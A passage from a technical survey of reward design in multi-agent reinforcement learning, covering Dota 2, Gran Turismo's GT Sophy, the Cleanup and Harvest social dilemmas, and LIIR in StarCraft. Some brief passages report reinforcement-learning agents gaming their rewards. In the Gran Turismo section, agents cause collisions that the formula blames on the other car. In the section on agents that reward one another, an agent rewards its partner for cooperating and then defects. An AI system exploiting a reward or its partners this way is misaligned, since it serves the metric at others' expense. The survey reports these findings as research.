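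The engineers added the lane penalty after watching the agents play. Dota 2's map has three main paths, or lanes, and the agents had started to move along one of them as a group of five, which won fights but gave up the resources on the other two. The engineers began assigning heroes to random lanes in training and penalising them for leaving. The penalty was only meant to make the agents try something else. It did not describe good play, since the assignments were random. A later comparison showed that it had made little difference.

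The order of changes could matter as well. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, so an enemy can take it. Rerun had the item from the start and got worse once its agents began using it, but kept improving with the item banned. OpenAI Five received it late and did not have this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this was because OpenAI Five's team spirit was already 1 when the item arrived.

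### Training on wins alone

DeepMind's agents learned nothing when rewarded only for winning Capture the Flag, but the same approach partly worked in Dota 2. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent only for the result of the match. It reached a rating of 155, well above the rating of about 100 for a scripted program that could defeat beginners. It needed far more experience than an agent with the full reward and played the opening less effectively, but it learned to coordinate fights near the end of the match, close to when the reward arrived.

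The experiment also lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour. With the shorter horizon, a win 45 minutes away would have counted for less than a millionth of its value, so the agent would have had almost nothing to learn from early in the game. When an agent fails to learn from a reward for winning alone, a short horizon may therefore be as much the cause as the reward. The Capture the Flag agents had a horizon of about seven seconds in five-minute matches.

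OpenAI had seen a similar result in a one-against-one version of the game. An agent rewarded only for the game's outcome trained about ten times more slowly and reached a rating of 70, about the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for the best agent with event rewards. Some event rewards were unnecessary with enough training. The one-against-one agents had learned to block their own soldiers' path, a useful delaying tactic, from a reward for doing so, but a two-against-two agent that a team member left running over a holiday learned the tactic without that reward.

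These runs suggest that in Dota 2 the points mainly sped up training, though at this scale speed determined what was feasible. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days with the points, and at a tenth of the speed it would have needed about five years. Nobody ran the win-only agents long enough to find out whether they would have caught up.

An accident showed that the agent could win more often without earning more shaped reward. The network contained 128 numbers left over from an abandoned experiment in which team spirit varied from match to match. When a team member set them all to zero, the agent won about 55% of matches against its previous version, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed the improvement because the shaped reward barely changed. Selecting agents by match results could have favoured it.

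Large errors in the reward could also go unnoticed. OpenAI found that a version of its agent that had defeated amateur teams had been receiving a large penalty whenever a hero reached level 25. This was the highest level at the time, so many matches probably ended before the penalty applied. The bug is therefore only weak evidence that agents tolerate badly chosen weights.

### Sportsmanship in Gran Turismo

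*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent trained to beat top human drivers in a realistic racing game while respecting the sport's etiquette. The etiquette goal created a problem that OpenAI's team, which wanted only victory, did not have, because human stewards judge collisions in context and the rules leave them wide discretion.

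GT Sophy earned points for progress around the track and lost points for leaving it, hitting walls or losing grip. With these rewards alone, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it, because the agent made nearly as much progress in second place and overtaking risked a crash. The designers added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. This works like the subtraction in Dota 2, but applies only to relative position.

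Applying the subtraction to collision penalties would have defeated their purpose. If two cars touch and each loses 5 points, subtracting the other car's reward brings both back to zero, so neither is penalized. An agent might even gain by provoking an opponent into a penalty. A reward that treats every loss to an opponent as a gain cannot represent good sportsmanship, which benefits both drivers.

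According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line*, the team penalised agents for any collision in the first tests against expert players. It then tried to base penalties on blame, but as it modelled blame more closely, stewards and test drivers increasingly found the agents far too aggressive. One possible reason is that an agent can learn to cause contact for which the formula blames the other car. For the final races, the designers penalised every collision, regardless of fault, and added extra penalties for those that were probably unacceptable. The agents behaved better under these penalties, although they reflected the rules less accurately.

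Wurman and colleagues also removed parts of the collision penalties and raced the resulting agents four against four. The agents became notably more aggressive, and the human judges found them much too unsportsmanlike. The same collision penalty can also produce different behavior depending on the opponents in training. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, while those that faced aggressive opponents lost their competitive edge.

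The size of a penalty can be just as hard to get right. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trained cars to drive alone, a fixed penalty for touching a wall either had no effect or made the agent brake and stand still, depending on the penalty's size. The researchers solved this by basing the penalty on the car's kinetic energy. A later agent, in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025), had two penalties for hitting other cars, one constant and one that grew with the square of the difference in speed. The second was a hundred times larger at a difference of 10 metres per second than at 1.

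Experts refined GT Sophy's reward for years, but other rewards can also work well. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared it with many rewards written by a language model. A reward's similarity to the experts' version correlated only weakly (−0.177) with its agent's finishing position. The agents in this comparison had a fifth of the usual training, so a stronger correlation could emerge with more training.

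## Rewards evolved for the individual or the group in social dilemmas

In Capture the Flag, football and Dota 2, team-mates win or lose together. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but if every agent does so, they all do badly. The designers may care about the group's total return, while the game rewards each agent only for what it collects itself. Selecting the agents with the highest individual returns can then make the group worse off, because an agent can do well at the others' expense.

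### Cleanup and Harvest

Two games from DeepMind have become standard tests of this problem. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), groups of five agents played them for 1,000 steps at a time. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while waste covers less than 40% of a nearby river. Waste keeps building up, and each episode starts with it just above that level. To clean the river, an agent has to leave the field, and it earns no reward for cleaning.

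In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing a new apple if three or more apples are nearby, and a 0.5% chance if only one is. If none are nearby, the spot stays empty for good.

In both games, an agent can fine another. This costs the agent 1 point and its target 50.

Hughes and colleagues call a game a sequential social dilemma if it has cooperative and defecting policies that meet certain conditions. An agent must do better when all agents cooperate than when all defect or when it alone cooperates. Defecting must also bring more reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, when many do, or in both cases. "Sequential" means that cooperating takes a course of behaviour, such as regular cleaning, rather than a single choice.

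Agents that learned only from their own points did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues object to fixing this by giving every agent the group's total, much as full team spirit did in Dota 2. They argue that an agent would then be rewarded for apples it had nothing to do with, which can make it lazy, and that the problem gets worse in larger groups. They also wanted to find out what in an individual leads to cooperation, and by using a group reward they would have assumed the answer.

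### Hand-set envy and guilt

Their alternative came from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes. An agent with this dislike has the internal reward

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\, 0)$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward and $N$ the number of agents. The weight $\alpha$ penalises the agent when others are ahead of it, roughly envy, and $\beta$ penalises it for being ahead, roughly guilt. The envy term is a relative of the conceding penalty, since both lower an agent's reward when others score. A conceding penalty applies to every goal the opponents score, however, while envy applies only to agents that are ahead. Because agents eat apples at different times, the program compares running totals in which older points gradually fade.

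Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of $\alpha = 5$ and a guilt weight of $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose that four agents have 10 points each and a fifth has 20, and that one of the four is envious, with $\alpha = 5$ and no guilt. Its internal reward is $10 - \frac{5}{4} \times 10 = -2.5$. If it fines the leader, it drops to 9 points and the leader to −30, and its internal reward rises to $9 - \frac{5}{4} \times 3 = 5.25$. The fine therefore raises the envious agent's internal reward by 7.75, while the group's total falls from 60 to 9.

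The experiments showed a similar pattern. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, because it fined agents that took too much. The group ate many more apples but lost a large part of the gain to fines. Envy did not help in Cleanup, where fines do not make cleaning more attractive.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river and the group's return was high. Cleaning grows apples for the others, so it quickly reduces an agent's lead. But most of the group had to be guilty, because selfish agents could take advantage of guilty ones. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little.

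Both penalties also warned agents early about damage that would otherwise show up much later. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

Agents with these rewards pursued equality even when it gained them nothing. In a small two-player game, guilty agents gave away apples they could have eaten. In another, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples.

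### A reward network with fourteen numbers

People had chosen the form of these rewards, and different games needed different ones. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let PBT find the social part of the reward. Each agent's internal reward was its own points plus the output of a very small neural network:

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{task}} + \mathbf{v}^{\mathsf{T}}\sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b})$$

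The input $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a list of five numbers, one per player, with the agent's own first. Each number measures how well that player has done recently. It rises by 1 when the player eats an apple and shrinks by 2.5% per step, so an apple eaten 40 steps ago counts for a little over a third as much as one eaten now. The network has two hidden units, each of which adds up the inputs with its own weights and a constant, and $\sigma$ replaces negative sums with zero. The network has fourteen parameters to evolve: ten in $\mathbf{W}$, two in $\mathbf{b}$ and two in $\mathbf{v}$. These are enough to express a simple form of envy, by comparing the average of the other players' numbers with the agent's own.

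Mutation changed these numbers by adding or subtracting 0.1, so a weight could change sign, unlike in Capture the Flag. Selection could therefore determine whether another agent's apple counted as good or bad.

The population had 50 agents, who played in groups of five. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of forming groups and selecting reward networks. Random matching could put any five agents together, while assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. The ranking was based on time spent cleaning in Cleanup, and on how far an agent's return fell below its group's average in Harvest.

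Another scheme kept the reward networks in a separate population from the policies. In each game, all five players shared one reward network drawn from that population but had different policies. The scheme scored each policy by its individual return and the reward network by the return of the whole group.

| Matching | Reward network | Group return in Cleanup | Group return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
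| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | One per agent, selected on the agent's return | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | Same as with random matching | Same as with random matching |
| Assortative | One per agent, selected on the agent's return | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared by the group, selected on the group's return | About as high as with assortative matching | About as high as with assortative matching |

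A group in Harvest gets a return of 400 when everyone eats as fast as possible. The shared networks also did about as well as the hand-set inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. In a variant, the reward network took as input each player's estimate of its future reward instead of its recent reward. This version was less stable and usually did worse, probably because the estimates were of little use until the agents had learned to make good ones.

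### Which level selection acts on

Some arithmetic helps explain the table. Suppose an agent that cleans gives up 10 apples it could have eaten, and its work provides 4 extra apples for each of the five agents, itself included. The group gains 20 apples for a cost of 10, but the cleaner ends up 6 apples worse off. Now compare a reward network that makes agents clean with one that doesn't. Let $q$ be the probability that a cleaner's co-player also cleans, minus the same probability for a non-cleaner. The average advantage of the network that leads to cleaning is then

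$$4 - 10 + (4 \times 4)\,q = 16q - 6$$

With random matching and a separate network for each agent, $q$ is about 0. Cleaners then lose 6 apples relative to the rest, so selection removes the networks that make agents clean, no matter how much they help the group. If cleaners always play with cleaners, $q$ is 1 and they gain 10 apples relative to the rest. They break even when $q$ is 0.375. Biologists use similar reasoning to explain why animals help their relatives, and *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding agents directly according to how many simulated genes they share. One agent could then cooperate with two others that are hostile to each other.

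The evolved internal reward therefore comes to serve either the individual or the group, depending on which one selection acts on. Even if an agent's network can express concern for others, selection on individual returns will keep the selfish versions. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model, in which the fastest-growing lineage takes each action as often as the environment rewards it, whether or not people ought to value the result. The same choice between individual and group arises when internal rewards are learned by gradients instead of evolution. For example, the method in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts each agent's own weights according to how the team then performs.

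Sharing a reward network within the group may matter more than scoring the network by the group's return. If all five players have the same reward network, their average individual return is a fifth of the group's total, so both scores rank networks in the same order. An untested alternative would give each agent its own network but score it by the group's return. This should also select for cooperation, though more slowly, because each network's score would depend on the other four too.

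Assortative matching without a reward network had no effect, even though it would have grouped cleaners together. A likely reason is that copied policies stopped cleaning because they were not rewarded for it.

The moderate gain in Harvest from individually selected networks may have come from correcting the agents' short-sightedness. The agents learned with a discount factor of 0.99, so an apple 200 steps away counted for only 13% of its value, whereas selection used the return from all 1,000 steps. An agent that leaves a few apples standing can itself benefit when they regrow, so individual selection could somewhat favour restraint. In Cleanup, the main obstacle is that others enjoy most of the benefit, which longer foresight would not change.

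### What the evolved networks rewarded

The best shared networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights in $\mathbf{v}$ ended up close to zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a simple reward for other agents' apples was enough. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, which they interpret as a more complex reward that discouraged over-harvesting.

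The weights on the individual players' apples were mostly positive in both games, so both hidden units would respond to how much the whole group had eaten rather than to the gap between one agent and the rest. If the two units had output weights of opposite sign, the network could reward eating up to a point and penalise it beyond that. If so, evolution produced a reward unlike the envy and guilt rewards that people had designed for the same games. Nobody tested this by editing the evolved networks and retraining the agents.

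Evolved social rewards also have to be interpreted together. In two runs of the simulation in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), prey evolved a positive weight on predators, which on its own looks like an attraction to danger. These prey had also evolved strongly positive weights on other prey and lived in larger groups, which seem to have protected them. Prey without this combination relied more on escaping.

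A high group return does not show that agents have learned restraint. In some versions of Harvest, agents can temporarily remove each other from play instead of imposing fines. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, agents in these versions preserved the apples by removing their competitors. Selection based on the group's return could reward this as readily as voluntary restraint if the group collected as many apples.

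### Agents that reward one another

Group-level selection needs someone to add up the group's return and use it to choose reward networks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) removed that need in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, where each agent has a policy and a separate incentive network that observes the other agents' actions and gives them rewards. Training repeats the following steps.

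1. The agents play, and each updates its policy using its task reward plus whatever the others gave it.
2. They play again with the updated policies.
3. Each agent adjusts its incentive network to raise its own task return in this second round, minus a charge for the rewards it gave.

The outer search thus looks for incentives that serve the giver, through their effect on what the recipient learns.

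In a game called Escape Room, an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but another agent has to hold a lever and loses 1 point for doing so. Two ordinary learners never solved it, because neither had a reason to hold the lever. Agents with incentive networks could give each other up to 2 points, more than the lever-holder loses, and came close to the best possible total of 9. Yang and colleagues also gave ordinary learners an action for rewarding others. These agents succeeded only sometimes, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes, and the giver's total for the current episode doesn't include those episodes.

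In Cleanup, with two agents on small maps, one agent learned to clean while the other ate nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they ate more apples than inequity-averse agents did, and almost as many as a pair trained centrally to maximise their joint reward.

Cooperation can therefore arise when each agent optimises only its own return, as long as agents can reward one another. But agents still learn to give rewards that benefit themselves. Yang and colleagues paired one of their reward-giving agents with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. The agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. Their joint reward was about −3, compared with about −2 when both agents could give rewards. Recipients also could not refuse rewards, and Yang and colleagues leave open how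 to prevent agents from using rewards to exploit others.

The incentives were not entirely stable. Late in training, the apple-eating agent in Cleanup began to reward shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste. Its partner hardly ever missed by then, so the mistake did no harm. Similarly, good inborn behaviour let bad evaluations persist in Ackley and Littman's artificial world.

### Refitting a group to a new objective

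Designers may also change their minds about what a group of agents should achieve. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) asked whether agents with existing rewards could adapt to a new objective by learning how much of their rewards to share.

They found that sharing cannot reach every objective. In one of their examples, two agents each choose an effort $x$ between 0 and 1. An agent's effort costs it $x^2$, and costs the other agent $(1-x)^2$. Selfish agents choose 0, while 0.5 is best for the pair. Suppose that agent 1 takes on a share $a$ of its own costs and $b$ of agent 2's, and agent 2 takes on the rest. The efforts they settle on are

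$$x_1 = \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

Both efforts are below 0.5 if $a$ is greater than $b$, and above 0.5 if $b$ is greater, so no division of the costs makes one agent work hard and the other hardly at all. Kwon and colleagues show that any pair of efforts becomes reachable if agents may also ignore part of the costs. Sharing has no effect on agents whose rewards are already identical, because every weighted average of identical rewards is the same reward. For example, it could not change the rewards of the five heroes on a Dota 2 team with full team spirit.

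The method was more successful in a seven-player version of Cleanup. Agents that all maximised the group's total did well, but two or three of them did all the cleaning. The researchers then had agents learn to share rewards, using the total minus a penalty for inequality as the objective. Together, these agents earned about as much as the first group and divided it far more evenly. Reward sharing failed to produce an efficient group when the objective was the total alone, so here too the quantity that designers wanted to raise was not the best one to train on.

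The agents trained for both total and equality also had the highest average score in tests with unfamiliar partners. They outscored agents trained in the test situations, though that training may not have run to completion. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to take turns, which works with many kinds of partner. The results come from only three training runs per objective.

### Is it learned cooperation?

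Researchers disagree about whether agents have learned to cooperate if their rewards were changed to make cooperation attractive. Suppose that two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner 0. If an agent's internal reward is the sum of both players' points, cooperating brings it 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 4 instead of 2 against a defector, so it will cooperate whatever its partner does. Two such agents earn 3 points each per round, but a selfish partner can defect every round, earning 4 points and leaving the agent with none. Critics argue that the agent has not solved the dilemma, because the dilemma does not exist under its internal reward.

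*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) adds that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt such a reward. It proposes voluntary transfers of real points instead. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep if the transfers are to resolve the dilemma. In the example, suppose each agent keeps a share $s$ of its points and gives the rest to its partner. Against a cooperator, an agent then gets 3 for cooperating and $4s$ for defecting, so $s$ can be at most 0.75. The same limit applies against a defector.

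Most social rewards use the other agents' rewards as an input, but *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) points out that this information rarely exists outside simulations. Success with this information therefore doesn't show that agents could learn to cooperate without it. In the paper's proposed method, each agent estimates the others' rewards from its own experience, assuming that everyone values the same things. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their agents had perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, and suggested adding noise or even deception.

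Defenders of social rewards reply that people have such motives too. Hughes and colleagues treat inequity aversion as a property of individuals and ask whether cooperation emerges when individuals who have it learn together. Their agents still had to discover how to clean, share the work and punish over-harvesting. The experiments of Wang and colleagues strengthen this reply, because nobody wrote concern for others into the reward. However, they chose to select on the group's return, which already favours cooperation.

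The two sides partly disagree about what they want to explain. If the aim is for a group of agents built by the same designers to do well, changing their rewards is legitimate. If agents will meet partners built by others, they also need to resist exploitation. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) sets this stricter standard, requiring an agent that learns only from its own reward to sustain cooperation, resist exploitation and induce cooperation from a partner that would otherwise defect.

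Some methods fall in between. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, give agents an added reward for reciprocating, so that they raise a partner's return after helpful actions and lower it after harmful ones. The partner can then learn to cooperate out of self-interest. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar arrangement with two language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where one player's payoff for mutual cooperation was raised and its partner's payoffs were left unchanged. When neither player was trained to influence the other's learning, both ended up defecting. When the player with the raised payoff had this training, its partner learned to cooperate despite its unchanged payoffs, and all runs ended in mutual cooperation.

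Another test is to remove the added reward. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained an agent with a simulated caregiver that rewarded it for reaching a goal. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the agent kept learning without that reward and soon stopped reaching the goal. A second agent had also learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it used its predictions as an internal reward after the caregiver left. This agent kept reaching the goal, and the method also worked when the caregiver had rewarded the agent for clearing another player's path. With a twelfth of the data, however, the predictions were poor. The agent's internal reward kept rising after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the goal less often and learned to move in loops instead.

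## Rewards learned by gradient for each member of a team

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, found that a team with a single known objective can do better by that objective if each member learns its own reward than if all are rewarded for the team's result. This can happen even though team-mates who share an objective face no social dilemma. The paper extended the optimal reward problem, the search for the reward that makes a limited learner do best, from one agent to several. The agents searched by gradient, estimating whether a small increase in a reward weight would raise or lower the team's score and adjusting the weight accordingly.

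### One agent for food, one for the shelter

In the Food-Shelter task, two agents occupy a grid of seven rows and five columns. The shelter is at the bottom, and walls divide the top into five corridors. Food appears at the end of one corridor, and when an agent gathers it, new food appears in another. The team gains 1 point for gathering food and loses 1 point for every step on which the shelter is broken. An intact shelter breaks with probability 0.3 at each step and stays broken until an agent repairs it. One agent should therefore stay at the shelter while the other fetches food.

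The agents chose each move by simulating between 50 and 500 possible futures, each two to eight steps long. They knew exactly how the grid worked but could not communicate, so each predicted its partner's moves from the partner's earlier ones. An agent that looks three steps ahead learns nothing from its simulations about food five steps away, so every direction seems equally good to it.

Each agent's internal reward was the team reward plus a bonus with one adjustable weight:

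$$r_i = r^{\text{team}} + w_i\left(1 - \frac{1}{c_i}\right)$$

$c_i$ is the number of steps since agent $i$ was last in its current location. The bonus term is 0 if the agent did not move on the last step and 0.9 if it was last there ten steps ago. A positive weight therefore rewards exploring, and a negative one rewards staying in familiar places. Both weights started at 0.

Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of team, giving each the same computing time per decision, including the time spent learning rewards. They also tested the teams in Pursuit, where two agents have to trap a fleeing prey in a corner and neither needs a special role.

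| Internal reward | Score in Food-Shelter | Score in Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward only | Far below the others | Well below the others |
| Team reward plus a bonus with one shared, learned weight | Slightly below the best | Best |
| Team reward plus a bonus with a learned weight for each agent | Best | Second |

Learning a reward was thus a better use of computing time than planning further ahead with the original one. Giving each agent its own reward helped only in the task with separate roles. In Pursuit, both agents needed nearly the same weight, and the shared version averaged their two gradient estimates, which probably made learning less noisy.

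Across 100 runs of Food-Shelter, one agent usually ended with a weight near zero and the other with a slightly positive one. Runs without this difference scored lower. The positive weight helped the food gatherer search the corridors, while its partner had little reason to leave the shelter.

However, the different weights did not always cause the division of labour. The published weights come from agents that planned eight steps ahead, and at that depth agents with only the team reward specialised just as well or better. When agents planned fewer steps ahead, the learned rewards led to much more specialisation. The exploration bonus therefore made up for short planning and does not show that the designers valued exploration.

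### How LIIR adjusts a reward

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) used gradients to train neural networks that produce rewards for a single agent. The method improved learning in all 15 Atari games in the study and in four of five simulated-body tasks with delayed rewards. *LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019), short for "learning individual intrinsic reward", extended the method to teams.

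In LIIR, a network with parameters $\eta$ gives agent $i$ a learned reward $u_{i,t}$ at each time step $t$. One round of training has four steps.

1. The agents play with their current policies, whose parameters are $\theta_i$. The program records their observations and actions and the team reward $r_t$.
2. For each agent, the program calculates a proxy return, which mixes the team reward with the agent's learned reward:

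$$G_{i,t} = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\left(r_k + \lambda\, u_{i,k}\right)$$

3. Each agent updates its policy to raise its own proxy return.
4. The program adjusts $\eta$ so that this policy update would have done more for the team's return.

The number $\lambda$ sets the share of the learned reward in the mix. It was 0.01 in the experiments, and other values gave similar results. Even with a small $\lambda$, the learned rewards could have had a substantial influence, because the network can compensate with larger outputs.

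For a simple version of the third step, let $g_{i,t}$ be the direction in which agent $i$'s parameters must move to make its recorded action at step $t$ more likely. This is the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability. The new parameters are

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha\sum_t g_{i,t}\,G_{i,t}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. LIIR also trains a proxy critic for each agent to predict its proxy return. The policy update then favours actions that turned out better than predicted. The derivation below leaves the critic out.

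The fourth step has to connect the learned reward to the team's expected return $J$. The reward parameters $\eta$ do not appear in $J$, which counts only the team reward, but they affect the new policies, and the new policies affect $J$. The chain rule multiplies these two effects:

$$\nabla_\eta J = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial \theta_i'}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\mathsf{T}} h_i, \qquad h_i = \nabla_{\theta_i'} J$$

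The vector $h_i$ is the direction in which agent $i$'s new parameters should move to help the team. The program can estimate it with an ordinary policy gradient that uses only the team reward. To get the other factor, differentiate the policy update with the recorded play held fixed. The old parameters and the team rewards do not depend on $\eta$ in this calculation, so only the learned rewards remain:

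$$\frac{\partial \theta_i'}{\partial \eta} = \alpha\lambda\sum_t g_{i,t}\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\nabla_\eta u_{i,k}\right)^{\!\mathsf{T}}$$

Substituting this into the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J = \alpha\lambda\sum_i\sum_t \left(g_{i,t}\cdot h_i\right)\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,\nabla_\eta u_{i,k}$$

The product $g_{i,t}\cdot h_i$ is positive if making the recorded action more likely would help the team. In that case the program raises the learned rewards that followed the action, and otherwise it lowers them.

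Suppose a soldier attacks or retreats with equal probability. Its team wins 70% of battles if it attacks and 30% if it retreats, and a win is worth 1 point. In one battle, the soldier attacks but its team loses. The learned reward for attacking, $\eta$, starts at 0, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$. If the soldier's policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and attacks with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then $g = 1 - p = 0.5$. The update is $\theta' = 0.1 \times 0.5 \times \eta$, so $\partial\theta'/\partial\eta = 0.05$. The team's return is $0.3 + 0.4p$, so $h = 0.4\,p(1-p) = 0.1$. The gradient is $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$, so the reward for attacking rises even though the team lost this battle.

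### The StarCraft battles

Du and colleagues tested LIIR in four small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. One battle had three marines per side, and another had eight. The other two mixed stalkers, which shoot, with zealots, which fight at close range. One of these had two stalkers and three zealots per side, and the other had three stalkers and five zealots.

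The baselines learned from a team reward in several ways. Some agents learned independently, either by estimating the value of each action or by using an actor and a critic. Others had a central critic with information about the whole battle. COMA estimated how much an agent's action had contributed by comparing it with what the agent might have done instead. QMIX combined the agents' separate value estimates into an estimate for the team.

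LIIR outperformed these methods on the chosen maps. Its designers suggested that its advantage was large in the battle with three stalkers and five zealots because this was the most complicated of the four and gave the agents more reason to behave differently. But none of the baselines learned a single reward for the whole team, so the results cannot separate the benefit of individual rewards from the benefit of learning a reward at all, a distinction that mattered in Pursuit.

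*AIIR-MIX* (2023) replaced earlier methods' sum of team and individual rewards with a network that mixes them according to the situation, and reported better results in StarCraft than several leading methods. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) learned rewards that rank the agents, and added a constraint meant to ensure that a policy trained on these rewards still serves the original team reward.

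### What the learned rewards show

Du and colleagues called the rewards that LIIR assigned "insightful". They concluded from plots and a further check that a badly injured unit generally got a low learned reward for attacking, which makes sense if such a unit should retreat to survive. For the check, they took attacks by units with less than half their health from 100 test episodes and measured the cosine similarity between health and learned reward. It averaged 0.67 in the battle with three marines and 0.55 in the one with two stalkers and three zealots.

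These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because two unrelated lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity. For example, if the units' health were spread evenly between 0 and 50% and the learned reward for attacking were a positive constant, the similarity would be 0.87. Unless the researchers subtracted the averages first, a value of 0.67 does not show that the reward fell with health.

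The plots also gave limited support to the idea that individual rewards make agents behave differently. A review published with the paper pointed out that many of the agents' reward curves overlapped (NeurIPS, 2019). The researchers replied that most agents probably had similar observations. Similar agents may well need similar rewards, but then the curves are not evidence that LIIR gave them different roles.

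The researchers also tried a simpler game, in which two agents each hold a number and can raise it, lower it or leave it alone. The team reward rises as the numbers get closer to a target. The learned rewards distinguished moves towards the target from moves away from it. A move towards the target is always good in this game, so a reward that helps the next update also describes the task, whereas the best move in a battle depends on what the other units are doing and on what the agents have already learned.

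Even a clear pattern in the StarCraft plots would show only that a reward was useful at that moment of training, because the gradient depends on how the current policy needs to change. If injured units attack too often, a low reward for attacking makes them attack less. Once they have learned to retreat, the same reward may no longer have any effect. In the soldier example, the gradient is over a thousand times smaller when the soldier already attacks 99% of the time, so training hardly changes the learned reward, whether or not it is still appropriate.

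The learned reward is also only part of the reward that the agent receives. If the team reward already teaches the agents to kill opponents, the learned reward for doing so can stay near zero, even though killing opponents is central to winning. A better test of whether a learned reward captures the purpose of the task would be to freeze it at the end of training, use it to train new agents, and test them against unfamiliar opponents. If it worked only for the policies it was trained with, it would reflect only the corrections those policies needed.

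### Gradient and evolution

A gradient provides more information per match than evolution does. In Capture the Flag, each comparison between two agents gave one result for 13 reward weights, a neural network and several other settings together. A gradient estimates the effect of each reward parameter separately, so a reward can be a neural network with thousands of parameters, compared with 14 in the reward networks evolved for Cleanup and Harvest.

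The gradient method, however, must differentiate the policy update, and it needs a second critic or more play to estimate what would help the team. Evolution needs only match results, so it can also tune settings that have no useful derivative, and its agents can train in parallel.

Evolution also evaluates rewards over a longer period. LIIR adjusts a reward according to its effect on the next policy update, whereas a Capture the Flag agent played at least 1,000 matches between opportunities to copy another. Suppose an agent picks up the flag with probability $p$ and then carries it home with probability $q$, so it captures with probability $pq$. A small increase in $p$ raises the chance of a capture by $q$ times as much. The gradient towards rewarding pick-ups is therefore very small for a beginner with $q = 0.01$, and fifty times larger for an agent with $q = 0.5$. This means a gradient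 method would tend to build up the reward after the agent no longer needed much help.

Evolution can favour a reward for flag pick-ups earlier. Agents that start with a large reward for pick-ups get more practice at carrying the flag, and by the next comparison they may be winning more matches. The large early weight on pick-ups in Capture the Flag fits this pattern. A gradient method could account for later effects by differentiating through many policy updates, but it would have to store or recalculate all of them, and errors can build up.

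A gradient can change a weight's sign, turning a bonus into a penalty. If the soldier's team won 30% of battles when the soldier attacked and 70% when it retreated, the gradient would be −0.005 and the reward for attacking would become negative. Whether a weight can change sign depends on how designers set up the search. Mutation could change signs in the social dilemmas but not in Capture the Flag, and a gradient method cannot if its designers define the weight as always positive.

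### Looking beyond one update

Bilevel methods from 2026 aim for the gradient that LIIR only approximates: how the best policy for a reward would change if the reward changed. In the notation of the earlier bilevel problem, where $w$ stands for the reward weights and $M$ for the selection measure, this gradient is

$$\nabla_w M = -\,\nabla^2_{w\pi}J\,\left(\nabla^2_{\pi\pi}J\right)^{-1}\nabla_\pi M$$

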